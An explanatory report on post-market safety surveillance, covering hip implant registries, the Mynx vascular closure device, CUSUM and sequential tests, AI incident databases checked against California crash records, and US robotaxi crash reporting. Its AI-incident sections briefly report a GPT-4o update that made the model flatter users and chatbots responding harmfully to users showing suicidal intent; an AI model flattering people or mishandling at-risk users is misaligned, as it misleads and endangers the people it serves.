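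About three years passed between the first outlier finding and the worldwide recall. A shortage of data only partly explains the delay, since the registry had flagged both versions by 2008. Graves considers the episode a success for Australian surveillance, because surgeons there used the ASR much less after the warnings and Australia was the first country to remove it. According to evidence published by the Parliament of Australia, it did so ten months before other countries, although the dates above give eight. According to the same evidence, the regulator consults an eight-member working group, which includes the registry's director, on whether an implant's revision rate is acceptable.

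The recall elsewhere followed new British data. About 12% of resurfacing patients and 13% of conventional patients in the UK had needed revision within five years, according to DePuy's recall guide, as quoted in an Australian parliamentary inquiry report.

The Australian registry now identifies outliers in three stages. Software first flags any prosthesis whose revision rate is more than twice the median for its class, if the probability of seeing such an excess by chance is below 5% in a Poisson test. The registry's clinical directors and statisticians then adjust for confounding factors and calculate a hazard ratio. If the difference is still significant, an independent panel of orthopaedic surgeons decides whether to name the product in the annual report. Regulators and manufacturers can see revision data daily through secure portals, before the report comes out.

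The first stage tests many products at the 5% level, so it is bound to raise false alarms. The later stages can remove these, but they cannot catch a product that the software never flagged. The rule will not flag a prosthesis that fails 1.6 times as often as its class, however many patients receive it.

Implants can also stay on sale after registries name them as outliers. *Safety notices and registry outlier data measure different aspects of safety* counts 35 such brands of knee implant. Many registries do not name outlier products at all. *Quality and Utility of European Cardiovascular and Orthopaedic Registries* found that only 8 of 26 European orthopaedic registries reported the details of an outlier procedure, and none of 20 cardiovascular registries reported outliers for specific implants.

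### The Mynx closure device

Doctors often reach the heart's arteries through a puncture in the groin, then seal the hole with a vascular closure device. *Postmarket surveillance of vascular closure devices*, in Cardiac Interventions Today, recounts that one such device, Vasoseal, left the US market after an analysis of registry data linked it to more bleeding and other vascular complications (odds ratio 2.38). Resnic, Majithia and colleagues (2017) later tested whether software monitoring a registry could find such a problem early, in *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety*. They chose the Mynx, which some already suspected of causing more complications.

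The data came from a US registry that covers about 90% of procedures to open blocked heart arteries. For each patient the researchers estimated a propensity score, the probability that a patient with those characteristics would receive a Mynx instead of another device. They paired each Mynx patient with someone who had nearly the same score but received a different device. *Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification*, a follow-up study by Majithia, Matheny and colleagues, reports that the score used 15 variables, that the two scores in a pair could differ by at most 0.01, and that the two procedures had to fall within six months of each other. Every quarter the software added the new cases, matched everyone again and compared the complication rates.

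The first study included 73,124 Mynx patients treated between January 2011 and September 2013.

| Outcome | Mynx | Other devices | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any vascular complication | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.59 (1.42 to 1.78) |
| Bleeding at the puncture site | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.34 (1.10 to 1.62) |
| Transfusion | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.23 (1.13 to 1.34) |

All the alerts recurred in a separate sample of 48,992 patients treated in 2014 and 2015. The Australian registry's rule would not have flagged this excess, because the excess is well short of a doubling.

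No single hospital could have detected the Mynx's higher complication rate on its own. The follow-up study covered 109,857 Mynx patients at 1,479 centres, an average of about 74 per centre over more than four years. At the measured rates, that many patients would have about 0.9 vascular complications with the Mynx and 0.5 with other devices.

In the first study, the software raised a lasting alert after nine months of data. When Majithia and colleagues added records going back to July 2009, the alert came a year earlier, in the third quarter of 2010. Doctors implanted 24,949 Mynx devices between the two alert dates. The paper estimates that a recall at the earlier alert might have avoided between 952 and 1,035 vascular complications, but this looks too high. The study's own rates imply only about 516 fewer complications even if all 109,857 patients had received another device. The published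 figure seems to count every complication after the alert, including those that patients would have had with a different device.

Resnic and colleagues published in 2017, more than five years after their software first raised the lasting alert. An accompanying editorial recommended that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warn doctors, and the manufacturer, Cardinal Health, replied that it had data supporting the device's safety, according to Fox News' *Database analysis confirms more complications with artery sealing device*. Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has fully established what should follow such an alert. They suggest setting the risk thresholds for action in advance and acting on weaker evidence when the outcome is death.

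### Does the failure follow the product or the user?

The 15 matching variables describe the patient and the procedure. None identifies the doctor or the hospital, so matching alone cannot rule out that less skilled doctors happened to prefer the Mynx. The separate sample does not rule this out either, because the same doctors might have kept the same preference.

Crossed data, in which each deployer runs each model, can settle this kind of question. Suppose two deployers each run the same two AI models on 10,000 comparable tasks per model, and the fault lies in Model X.

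| Failures per 10,000 tasks | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer 1 | 200 | 100 |
| Deployer 2 | 200 | 100 |

Model X fails twice as often whoever runs it. If the fault lies with Deployer 1 instead, the pattern turns on its side.

| Failures per 10,000 tasks | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Deployer 2 | 100 | 100 |

With many deployers and models, an analyst fits a regression that has a term for each:

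**expected failures = E × model factor × deployer factor**

Here E is the number of failures predicted from the difficulty of the tasks, calculated as for hospitals. The regression estimates all the factors together, which matters when deployers use the models in different proportions. In the second table, if Deployer 1 runs 9,000 tasks on Model X and 1,000 on Model Y, and Deployer 2 does the reverse, Model X will have 190 failures in 10,000 tasks and Model Y will have 110. Model X would look worse if only the models were compared, even though each deployer has the same failure rate with both.

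If each deployer uses only one model, two of the four cells are empty. Suppose Deployer 1 has 200 failures with Model X, and Deployer 2 has 100 with Model Y. Model X may be twice as bad as Model Y, Deployer 1 may be twice as bad as Deployer 2, or Model X may be four times as bad and Deployer 1 twice as careful. All three explanations fit the data, and more cases of the same kind would not distinguish them. Data from many single-model deployers would help only if those that chose Model X are otherwise similar to those that chose Model Y, which cannot be determined from the failure counts.

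Two models can be compared even when most deployers use only one of them, if a few use both. The whole comparison then depends on those few being typical. A deployer that switches from one model to the other can also serve this purpose, if nothing else changed at the same time.

The multiplicative model can also go wrong when a fault arises only from a particular combination of model and deployer. If Deployer 1's instructions clash only with Model X, that combination might have 400 failures and the other three 100 each. A regression without a term for the combination would attribute some of the extra failures to Model X and some to Deployer 1, even though they occur only when the two are used together.

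*Dynamic early identification of hip replacement implants with high revision rates* (Begun, MacGregor and colleagues, 2020) applied a version of this approach to about 250,000 British hip replacements from 2004 to 2012. It gave each operating unit its own unobserved multiplier on the risk of revision. The multipliers had an estimated variance of 0.144, or a standard deviation of about 38%. Users did differ, but this did not explain the failures of the ASR cup, which triggered repeated alarms with or without the multipliers. Including them delayed the first alarm by only one quarter.

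The researchers also used timing to separate the product's effects from the user's. They did not count revisions within three months of surgery as implant failures, because those might reflect the surgeon's technique or complications after the operation. This exclusion also hides any product fault that appears that early.

For AI, this kind of analysis requires recording the deployer and the exact model version for every case, including the successful ones. A brand name would be too coarse. Michigan's joint registry, described in *Total Hip and Knee Arthroplasty Implant Revision Risk to 5 Years*, stores implant catalogue numbers and links a revision to the original operation even if the two took place at different participating hospitals. It also helps to record components. The two ASR hip systems used the same cup, and Begun and colleagues got lasting alarms for both systems and for the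 cup. An AI record could similarly identify the model, the search tool and the filter separately.

### A running score

An annual comparison can leave a fault undetected for months after the evidence is sufficient. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, updates a score after every period. The analyst first chooses a ratio R that would be worth detecting, such as a doubling of the failure rate. If a period has O failures against E expected, the new score is

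**S_new = max(0, S_old + O·ln R − (R − 1)·E)**

The amount added is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing O failures if the true ratio is R, divided by the probability if the true ratio is 1. Both probabilities assume Poisson counts. The score rises with evidence for the higher rate and falls with evidence against it.

With R = 2 and 2 expected failures a month, each failure adds 0.69 and each month subtracts 2.

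| Month | Failures | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.61 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | +0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 5 | +1.47 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 4 | +0.77 | 2.32 |

The score never goes below zero, so a good record cannot offset later failures. Suppose a deployer has one failure a month for twenty months, half the expected number, and then an update raises its failures to four a month. Without the floor, the score would have fallen to about −26 by the update and would need 34 months to return to zero. With the floor, the score starts rising from zero immediately after the update.

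R also determines how large an excess must be before the score tends to rise. With R = 2, the true ratio must exceed 1.44, which is (R − 1)/ln R. A deployer with a lasting ratio of 1.25 will therefore set off few alarms, and an analyst who wants to detect an excess of that size needs a smaller R.

The score can also change after every case. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, gives a formula in which a death adds ln[R/(1 − *p* + R*p*)] and a survival adds ln[1/(1 − *p* + R*p*)], which is negative, where *p* is the patient's predicted risk of death. With R = 2, a death adds 0.67 if the predicted risk was 2% and 0.29 if it was 50%, so the score accounts for the difficulty of each case.

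### Delay against false alarms

An alarm sounds when the score reaches a chosen threshold. A lower threshold detects problems sooner but raises more false alarms. For the example above, theory gives a minimum average time until a false alarm and an approximate delay in detecting a true doubling.

| Threshold | Average wait for a false alarm | Average delay in detecting a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | At least 20 months | About 4 months |
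| 5 | At least 12 years | About 6 months |
| 7 | At least 91 years | About 9 months |

The minimum wait grows exponentially with the threshold (it is e^h months for a threshold of h), while the delay grows only linearly. Raising the threshold can therefore greatly reduce false alarms while adding only a few months' delay. If one body watches 200 ordinary deployers, a threshold of 5 could produce up to 16 false alarms a year, and a threshold of 7 no more than about two.

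Repeating an ordinary significance test each quarter is a poor substitute, because each look at the accumulating data is another chance of a false alarm, as *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a course text on clinical trials, warns. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm over five evenly spaced looks and about 25% over twenty, which is five years of quarterly checks. The Mynx researchers avoided this problem by adapting the O'Brien-Fleming method, which requires very strong evidence early on. In its standard form with five looks, the difference must reach 4.56 standard deviations at the first look but only 2.04 at the last.

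Another solution, the sequential probability ratio test, adds up the same likelihood scores as CUSUM but lets the total fall below zero. Analysts conclude that the failure rate is too high if the total reaches an upper limit, or acceptable if it reaches a lower one. According to lecture notes from the University of Oxford, the test's main advantage is that no other sequential test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

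*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied this test to 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts. The settings allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a doubling in the odds of death. The usual limits for those settings are about 2.89 and −2.25. Over 83 hospital-years, the sequential test raised six alerts at three hospitals, which roughly agreed with the state's annual public reports of five high-mortality results at two hospitals.

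Harold Shipman, an English family doctor convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients, is an extreme case of harm that follows the user. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied the test retrospectively to deaths among his patients aged 65 and over, as well as to Bristol's records and adult heart surgery. A retrospective test can show whether existing death records would have triggered an alarm, but the analysts already knew whom to examine. A real system would have had to watch every family doctor. If it watched 10,000 of them and each ordinary doctor had a false alarm once a century on average, about 100 innocent doctors would come under suspicion every year, some only because they looked after a nursing home. An alarm in Shipman's case would have justified looking at his records, and only that investigation could have shown whether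 his patients had been murdered or had died because they were frail.

Begun and colleagues monitored 236 types of cup and 1,178 combinations of cup and head, so they had to limit false alarms. They set their CUSUM to detect a hazard ratio of 1.5 and corrected for the number of products tested each quarter, aiming for one false alarm in about 40 years. When the model left out the term for the operating unit, five cups each raised one alarm during the eight years and none afterwards. Three of those cups had fewer than 60 patients. The researchers think these one-off alarms probably do not matter, and they put more weight on alarms that recur for widely used products. They accept that part of their correction still needs testing by simulation.

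Their method flagged the ASR cup in the last quarter of 2009, only a few months before the British registry's first notice in April 2010. The Australian registry had flagged the resurfacing version in 2007 with a much simpler rule, so fuller data may matter more than a better test. As with Bristol, the ASR cup's poor results had distorted the standard used to judge it. The cup accounted for 18% of resurfacing patients in the comparison group, and when the researchers removed it, the estimated risk of resurfacing in general fell.

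### Late failures, beginners and changing products

Sequential methods can only react to failures that have already happened. In the British data, hip implants that paired a resurfacing cup with a metal head had the lowest revision rates of any type during the first three years, so an early comparison would have made them look safest, but they had the highest rates after about eight years.

Monitoring an early sign of trouble, such as small movements of the implant on precise X-rays, can shorten the wait. *Association of acetabular implants with sensitive radiographic surveillance on revision rates*, a study of five registries, found that cups without published monitoring of this kind had revision rates 1.8 percentage points higher at ten years than cups with it, against a benchmark of about 5%. The monitoring may not have caused the difference, because manufacturers that test their products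 carefully may also design them better. An AI deployer could use corrections by staff as an early sign of harm to customers, but it would first have to check that the two are correlated.

New products also have more users who are still learning them. Suppose each user fails in 2% of the first 50 uses of any product and in 1% thereafter. If everyone has used a new product 100 times, its failure rate so far is 1.5%, while an equally good established product with experienced users has a rate of 1%. The analyst can adjust for each user's experience with the product, but should still report the beginners' failures, because a product that takes 500 uses to learn is worse for its early patients than one that takes 50, even if experts do equally well with both.

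Missing outcomes create a different error. Begun and colleagues found a higher risk of revision for operations after the start of 2007, and suggest that the registry had missed early revisions in its first years. Michigan's registry can miss revisions done in another state. The Mynx data exclude complications that appeared after the patient left hospital. If such losses affect all products equally, the products can still be compared, but the absolute rates are too low.

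Products can also change while keeping their name. *Comparison of MynxGrip vascular closure device and manual compression* reports a randomised trial in which a later version, MynxGrip, had few serious complications and did not differ significantly from pressing on the artery by hand. In June 2024 the FDA approved another Mynx device, for veins (FDA, *MYNX CONTROL Venous Vascular Closure Device (VCD) 6F-12F*). The excess found between 2011 and 2013 is therefore weak evidence about the devices now called Mynx.

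Splitting the records by version avoids mixing different products but leaves less data on each. Majithia and colleagues instead grouped devices with the same mechanism and implanted parts into families to increase statistical power. AI models change much faster than implants. If a version is expected to have 2 failures a month but has 4 in its first month, and its developer then replaces it, its CUSUM reaches only 0.77, far below any useful threshold. Resetting the score with every version could hide a fault that persists across versions. If each record includes the exact version, an analyst can keep one running score for the whole family and compare the versions once it raises an alarm.

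## Public AI incident databases checked against a mandatory record

Joint registries can compare implants because hospitals report every operation, including those that go well. Nobody keeps such a record for most AI systems, so researchers use two public collections built mainly from news reports, the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Researchers can check how well such a collection tracks events involving autonomous vehicles, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous mileage every year.

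### How the databases gather and sort reports

Volunteers supply the AI Incident Database's submissions, mostly by sending in news articles they happened to read. Human editors look for a discrete incident in each submission and group the articles that describe the same one. In mid-2026, Mengesha and colleagues reported that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. It then held 1,460 incidents, up from 1,200 in October 2025.

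The OECD monitor is largely automated. A news service supplies clusters of articles about AI-related events, and language models label each cluster an incident if AI led to one of a fixed list of harms, a hazard if it plausibly could have, or unrelated. By mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It is larger partly because it counts some events more than once. It processes news in a rolling four-day window, so an accident in March and the resulting lawsuit in June can become two incidents. It also includes many composite narratives, which are articles about a pattern or a danger rather than a single event.

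Pooling the collections doesn't remove the duplicates. A German register that combines seven of them launched with 25,824 records, but several records may describe the same event, according to the Austrian news site Heute.

The overlap between two databases could in principle show how many incidents both miss. Suppose one lists 60 incidents of some kind, the other lists 100, and 30 appear in both. The first contains 30% of the incidents in the second. If the two lists are independent, the first probably contains about 30% of all such incidents, which makes the total about 200. But the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw on much the same news coverage, so an incident in one is more likely to be in the other, and this method would underestimate the total.

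Mengesha and colleagues break the probability that a harm enters these databases into six filters: detection, attribution to AI, recording, reporting, capture by the database and scope. If each filter passed half of the harms that reached it, 1.6% of all harms would enter the database. A fatal autonomous vehicle crash easily passes all six, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never appear, because no single applicant can see the pattern.

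These gaps matter less to someone who wants to know what kinds of failure exist, since one well-documented case is enough. The AI Incident Database's own case for a shared record is that, without one, every product team has to learn from scratch what kinds of failure are possible. Its examples include a recognition system that took the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate, and face-swapping software that criminals used to get past a financial identity check.

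The articles behind an entry can also help explain a failure. Sidhu and colleagues describe one of the database's classification schemes, which records the system's goal, its technical method and the cause of failure, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". An engineer looking for precedents needs this kind of label. Other schemes sort the same incidents by the resulting harm, which a regulator may need to know when deciding what to prioritise.

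### Seventy-five incidents and California's collision reports

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, by Sophia Abraham and colleagues, tests whether the AI Incident Database can also track a risk over time. The researchers compared monthly counts of the database's 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents, from July 2014 to February 2025, with California's collision reports. They say the two records overlap for 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74 months.

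The correlation between the two series was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Shifting the database series by two months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation to only 0.199. No shift of up to six months gave a statistically significant result.

Small numbers explain some of the low correlation. The database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while California received up to 22 collision reports. If collisions averaged ten a month with a standard deviation of five, and a database caught a random 7% of them, the correlation would be only about 0.4 even without bias. The measured correlation is well below that, so sparse data are probably not the whole explanation.

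The researchers also sorted the months of each series into six phases, including "no evidenced occurrence", "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". A month's label depends on how far its count is from its own series' average and on whether the count is rising. The two series had the same label in 13 of 85 months (15.3%).

Some labels will match by luck. To find out how many, the analyst multiplies the share of months that each series spends in a phase and adds up the products, which here gives 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement exceeds this, as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

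**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Here κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062, so agreement is only slightly better than chance.

Kappa is low partly because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months. The rules label such months "no evidenced occurrence", but California received at least one collision report every month, so those 46 months could never match. In the other 39 months, the labels matched 13 times, against about 8 expected by chance, which is better but still poor.

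The mandatory record also covers only California, while the database's incidents come from several states and were selected using automatic labels, which resulted in some odd inclusions. Of the three incidents rated most severe, one concerned the navigation app Waze, and another consisted of allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. A carefully cleaned list of Californian crashes might have matched the state's record better.

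To compare the timing of larger shifts, the researchers looked for changepoints, the dates when the average level of a series changes. Their algorithm cuts a series into segments so that each month lies close to its segment's average, and charges a penalty for every cut so that it doesn't cut too often. With the same penalty for both series, it found these changepoints:

| California's collision reports | AI Incident Database |
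|---|---|
| April 2020 | |
| February 2021 | February 2021 |
| December 2021 | |
| | October 2022 |
| August 2023 | |
| November 2024 | November 2024 |

The records can even move in opposite directions. The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. Over the next six months, autonomous-vehicle incidents in the database rose slightly, which the researchers attribute to a surge in press coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but anyone relying on the database would have seen no sign that collisions had fallen.

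### Correcting for delay and exposure

Reports of autonomous-vehicle incidents arrived an average of 170 days after the incident, so the researchers raised the counts for the most recent months. For example, if 60% of the reports about a month's incidents normally arrive within a few weeks, three incidents recorded by then become an estimated 3 / 0.6 = 5. This adjustment accounts for late reports but not for incidents that nobody ever reports.

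The choice of date can also change the trend. When the researchers counted incidents by the date they happened, one of their models showed a significant increase of 44% every 37 months. They mention that counting by report date had shown a decline.

To correct for growing use, an analyst can put exposure into a regression as an offset:

**log(expected incidents) = log(exposure) + a + b × time**

The offset has no coefficient to estimate, so doubling the exposure doubles the expected incidents, and *b* measures the trend in the rate per mile or per use. The researchers had autonomous-vehicle mileage from December 2020 to November 2024. Over those four years, the monthly number of incidents hardly changed, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. They infer that growing deployment explains the incident numbers, rather than growing risk. But if the rate were constant,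 a trend at least this strong would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time (*p* = 0.274), and the mileage data cover only California.

The accuracy of the offset depends on the exposure figures. Abraham and colleagues had no usage data for deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of real people, so they used the number of "stars" that people had given eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months. Between February and September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period they identified, yet the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the number of stars had also grown. The researchers leave open whether the risk had really returned to normal, and no mandatory record exists that could settle the question.

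### Whether expert readers do better

According to the summary of *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, experts reading the same database can find shifts that the statistics don't show. The researchers kept the Californian incidents, excluded Teslas because a human supervises them, and read the articles. They identified three events: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 that marked the company's arrival in California, and the Cruise accident of October 2023.

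The dates give this claim only limited support. The 2016 event came before the comparison period. June 2022 is six months after the nearest changepoint in the collision record, and October 2023 is two months after the nearest one. The readers came close to two of the five shifts and missed the other three, while the algorithm, using only the database, matched two of the five to the month. The readers did identify the rise and fall of Cruise, which the algorithm had missed, and gave a reason for both.

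The researchers read the articles themselves instead of using an expert panel. They did so years after the events, already knowing what had happened to Cruise, though they say they deliberately avoided using mileage and safety reports. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that mileage alone determines the number of incidents. Anyone monitoring the cars for safety would want to check that assumption. A fairer test would give readers who had not followed the field only the articles published up to a certain date, and record their judgements before anyone looked at the mandatory data.

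### One narrow question at a time

Mengesha and colleagues begin with a monitoring question rather than inferring risk from the database's totals. The question specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots, the opportunity is a request for support, the risk event is a harmful response and the timeframe is a calendar year.

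The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available.

| Tier | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash filings |
| 2 | An estimate that combines several partial sources |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts |
| 4 | None, so the analyst abstains |

Abstention is required if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree. Otherwise, the directions of the two trends determine the classification.

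| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The label "mitigating" can be misleading because total harm may still be growing. The researchers classified the chatbot study as "mitigating" even though total harm was growing in it.

That study first estimated that weekly US chatbot users grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. It then estimated exposure by applying OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. To estimate harm, it assumed that chatbots responded badly in 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The two drops reflect model updates that OpenAI had evaluated itself.

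The weight of 58.6% on "mitigating" depends on how much error the researchers allowed for in their estimates. They assumed that harm could be off by a factor of up to 2 and exposure by up to 1.5. By their formulas, a factor of 3 for harm would reduce that weight to about 39% and put 49% on "unclassifiable". But their simulation also treats the errors in harm and exposure as independent, although they had calculated harm from exposure. An error in the number of users would affect both and cancel out of the ratio, so in this respect the simulation overstates the uncertainty.

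The researchers worked through five questions in full but classified only two, this one and one on robotaxi crashes. They abstained on cyberattacks against large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams. The cyberattack data were too unclear to classify. Recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches in the financial sector as a whole rose from 927 to 1,300. Exposure was also unknown because failed attacks often go unreported.

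### How two entries became thousands of harms

The incident databases have a smaller role in this method. They set a minimum for the amount of harm, on the reasoning that the true total cannot be lower than what somebody has already recorded. A language model checks whether each entry matches the question and estimates how many harms it describes, and a program adds up the estimates. For chatbots and self-harm, the increase depends very heavily on what one counts.

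| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, harms estimated by the language model | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000-fold to 55,000-fold |
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 | 10-fold |
| OECD monitor, individual cases after removing duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |

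Two of the twelve entries for 2025, both composite narratives, account for nearly all of the harms in the top row. One concerns chatbot personas on several platforms that assessors judged to promote suicide, self-harm and other harms. The other concerns OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The program counted these users as harms, but they belong under exposure because they were at risk whether or not the chatbot responded badly. The method is meant to keep exposure and harm separate.

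The estimated number of harms, more than the matching of entries to the question, made the total wrong. Human raters' agreement on whether an entry matched had an average kappa of 0.68, and the language model's agreement with them was 0.81, although only four people took part. The published agreement figures do not cover the harm estimates.

The inflated total hardly affected the final classification, because even 10,014 is far smaller than the estimated 4 million harmful conversations. Such inflation could matter a great deal for rarer harms. The program counted between 15 and 71 wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in 2024. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, had documented two that year and ten in total by then. The group's list is surely incomplete, but the program's count isn't a reliable minimum, because it may include allegations, near-harms and composite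 stories.

### From incidents to company filings

Securities filings are another record that companies must produce. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) examined whether investors learn of AI incidents from these filings. They matched 1,389 entries in the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, to companies listed in the US and found 307 incidents at 21 companies. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and special-event reports over the next 12 months and noted the most specific disclosure: the incident itself, a legal consequence of it, general language about that kind of risk, or nothing.

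A company that warns every year that its AI may produce inaccurate output has told investors nothing about a particular failure, so it matters a great deal whether such general language counts as disclosure. *Whose Risks Count?* matches incidents to filings by type of risk, so it could count such a warning. The study compares each of 1,901 incidents with the filings before and after it. To check whether companies simply list every risk they can think of, the researchers shuffle the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year. If the real pairs match no better than the shuffled ones, the filings are not a response to the incidents.

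A company can leave an incident out of its filings without breaking the rules, because US companies generally have to report what would matter to an investor. A harm that is grave for one person may be financially trivial for a very large company. Because both studies started from the database, neither can show what it missed. To find those gaps, someone would have to start with the filings and look for AI failures that never made the news.

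### Reports from the people affected

Most people harmed by an AI system will never appear in a newspaper or a securities filing. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting reports directly from them. Anyone affected by a particular system could report a bad experience, and the reporting channel's operator would combine the reports and decide in advance what pattern would lead to action. Existing incident databases cover any AI system and mostly contain news events, so adding up their entries reveals little about how one product behaves.

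Something like this happened informally in April 2025, when OpenAI's update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users. Flattery is easy to show in a funny screenshot, and so many people posted examples on Twitter that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Reddit users also described relatives whose conversations with ChatGPT had fed spiritual delusions over several weeks, but Dai and colleagues found no comparable public response from the company. They suspect that scattered personal stories had less effect than many similar posts at once, though they accept that the problem was also harder to fix.

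Two American reporting systems illustrate the difference aggregating reports can make. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from them. The government's vaccine reporting system instead pools reports to detect side effects that appear unusually often. After doctors noticed heart inflammation following COVID-19 vaccination, analysis of these reports helped show that the added risk was concentrated in younger men. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison makes the benefit of aggregation plausible but doesn't prove it.

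The probability that someone reports a harm is still unknown, and it may differ between groups. One solution is to assume a limit on that difference. Suppose one group makes up 20% of a bank's loan applicants but files 50% of the complaints about its loan algorithm. Its members complain four times as often as everyone else. If they are at most twice as likely to report a given harm, they must be suffering harm at least twice as often. Checking a sample of applications could test the assumed limit.

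Who runs a reporting channel also affects what it can achieve. A developer knows when it changed the model and can fix a fault, but it can also ignore the reports. An outside body can apply public or legal pressure, but usually knows little beyond what people tell it. A deployer, such as a hospital that collects its doctors' complaints about an AI note-taking tool, can change how they use the tool and press the supplier for corrections, but it will not hear about the same error at other hospitals.

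## Robotaxis: rival companies under one crash-reporting order

A robotaxi logs every mile it drives and almost every collision, so its operator can calculate a failure rate more easily than most AI deployers can. In the United States, competing operators report their crashes to the same federal agency on the same form, but they do not have to report their mileage. Anyone can download every company's crash reports, but only Waymo publishes the driverless mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

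### What companies must report

In June 2021, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which required a list of named manufacturers and operators to report crashes. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has been in force since June 16, 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays fully engaged. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so it can't avoid reporting by handing control back to a person at the last moment.

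| Crash on a public road | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Within five days | No report for this alone |
| Other crash with more than $1,000 of damage | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Other crash with less damage | By the 15th of the next month, if the vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved | No report |

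The reporting period starts when the company learns of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and the company must report even if it has not yet checked whether the account is true. Late or false reports can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The 2025 amendment narrowed what robotaxi operators must report. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), an Inside Global Tech legal blog post on the earlier terms, describes a monthly duty to report all other crashes that involved an injury or any property damage. Since June 2025, an operator can leave out a minor bump from another car if it does $1,000 of damage or less. The number of reported crashes could therefore fall from that month even if the cars drove as before.

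Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three fields from the public: the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain (the places and conditions it was designed for). These are the fields an outside analyst most needs to trace a failure to a version or a setting. NHTSA still receives all three, and its chief counsel decides whether each claim of confidentiality is valid.

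NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, confirms that companies do not have to submit their fleet size or mileage. It also warns that a carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. This difference in reporting probability mostly affects Level 2 systems in privately owned cars. Robotaxi operators run their own heavily instrumented fleets, so their crash reports should be more complete.

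### How 736 crashes became 64

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers, published an attempt to calculate a crash rate from these reports. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers deleted hundreds of redundant records from the reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies had filed from 2021 to 2024. They then removed events in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place. This eliminated about a quarter of the reported crashes and left 736.

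Most of the 736 crashes were too minor to compare with human drivers' records. People generally have to tell the police about a crash only if it injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage, and about half of all crashes go unreported. The rules at the time required the companies to report even a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. So the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They coded a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, and as unlikely to be reported if someone complained of pain but left the scene.

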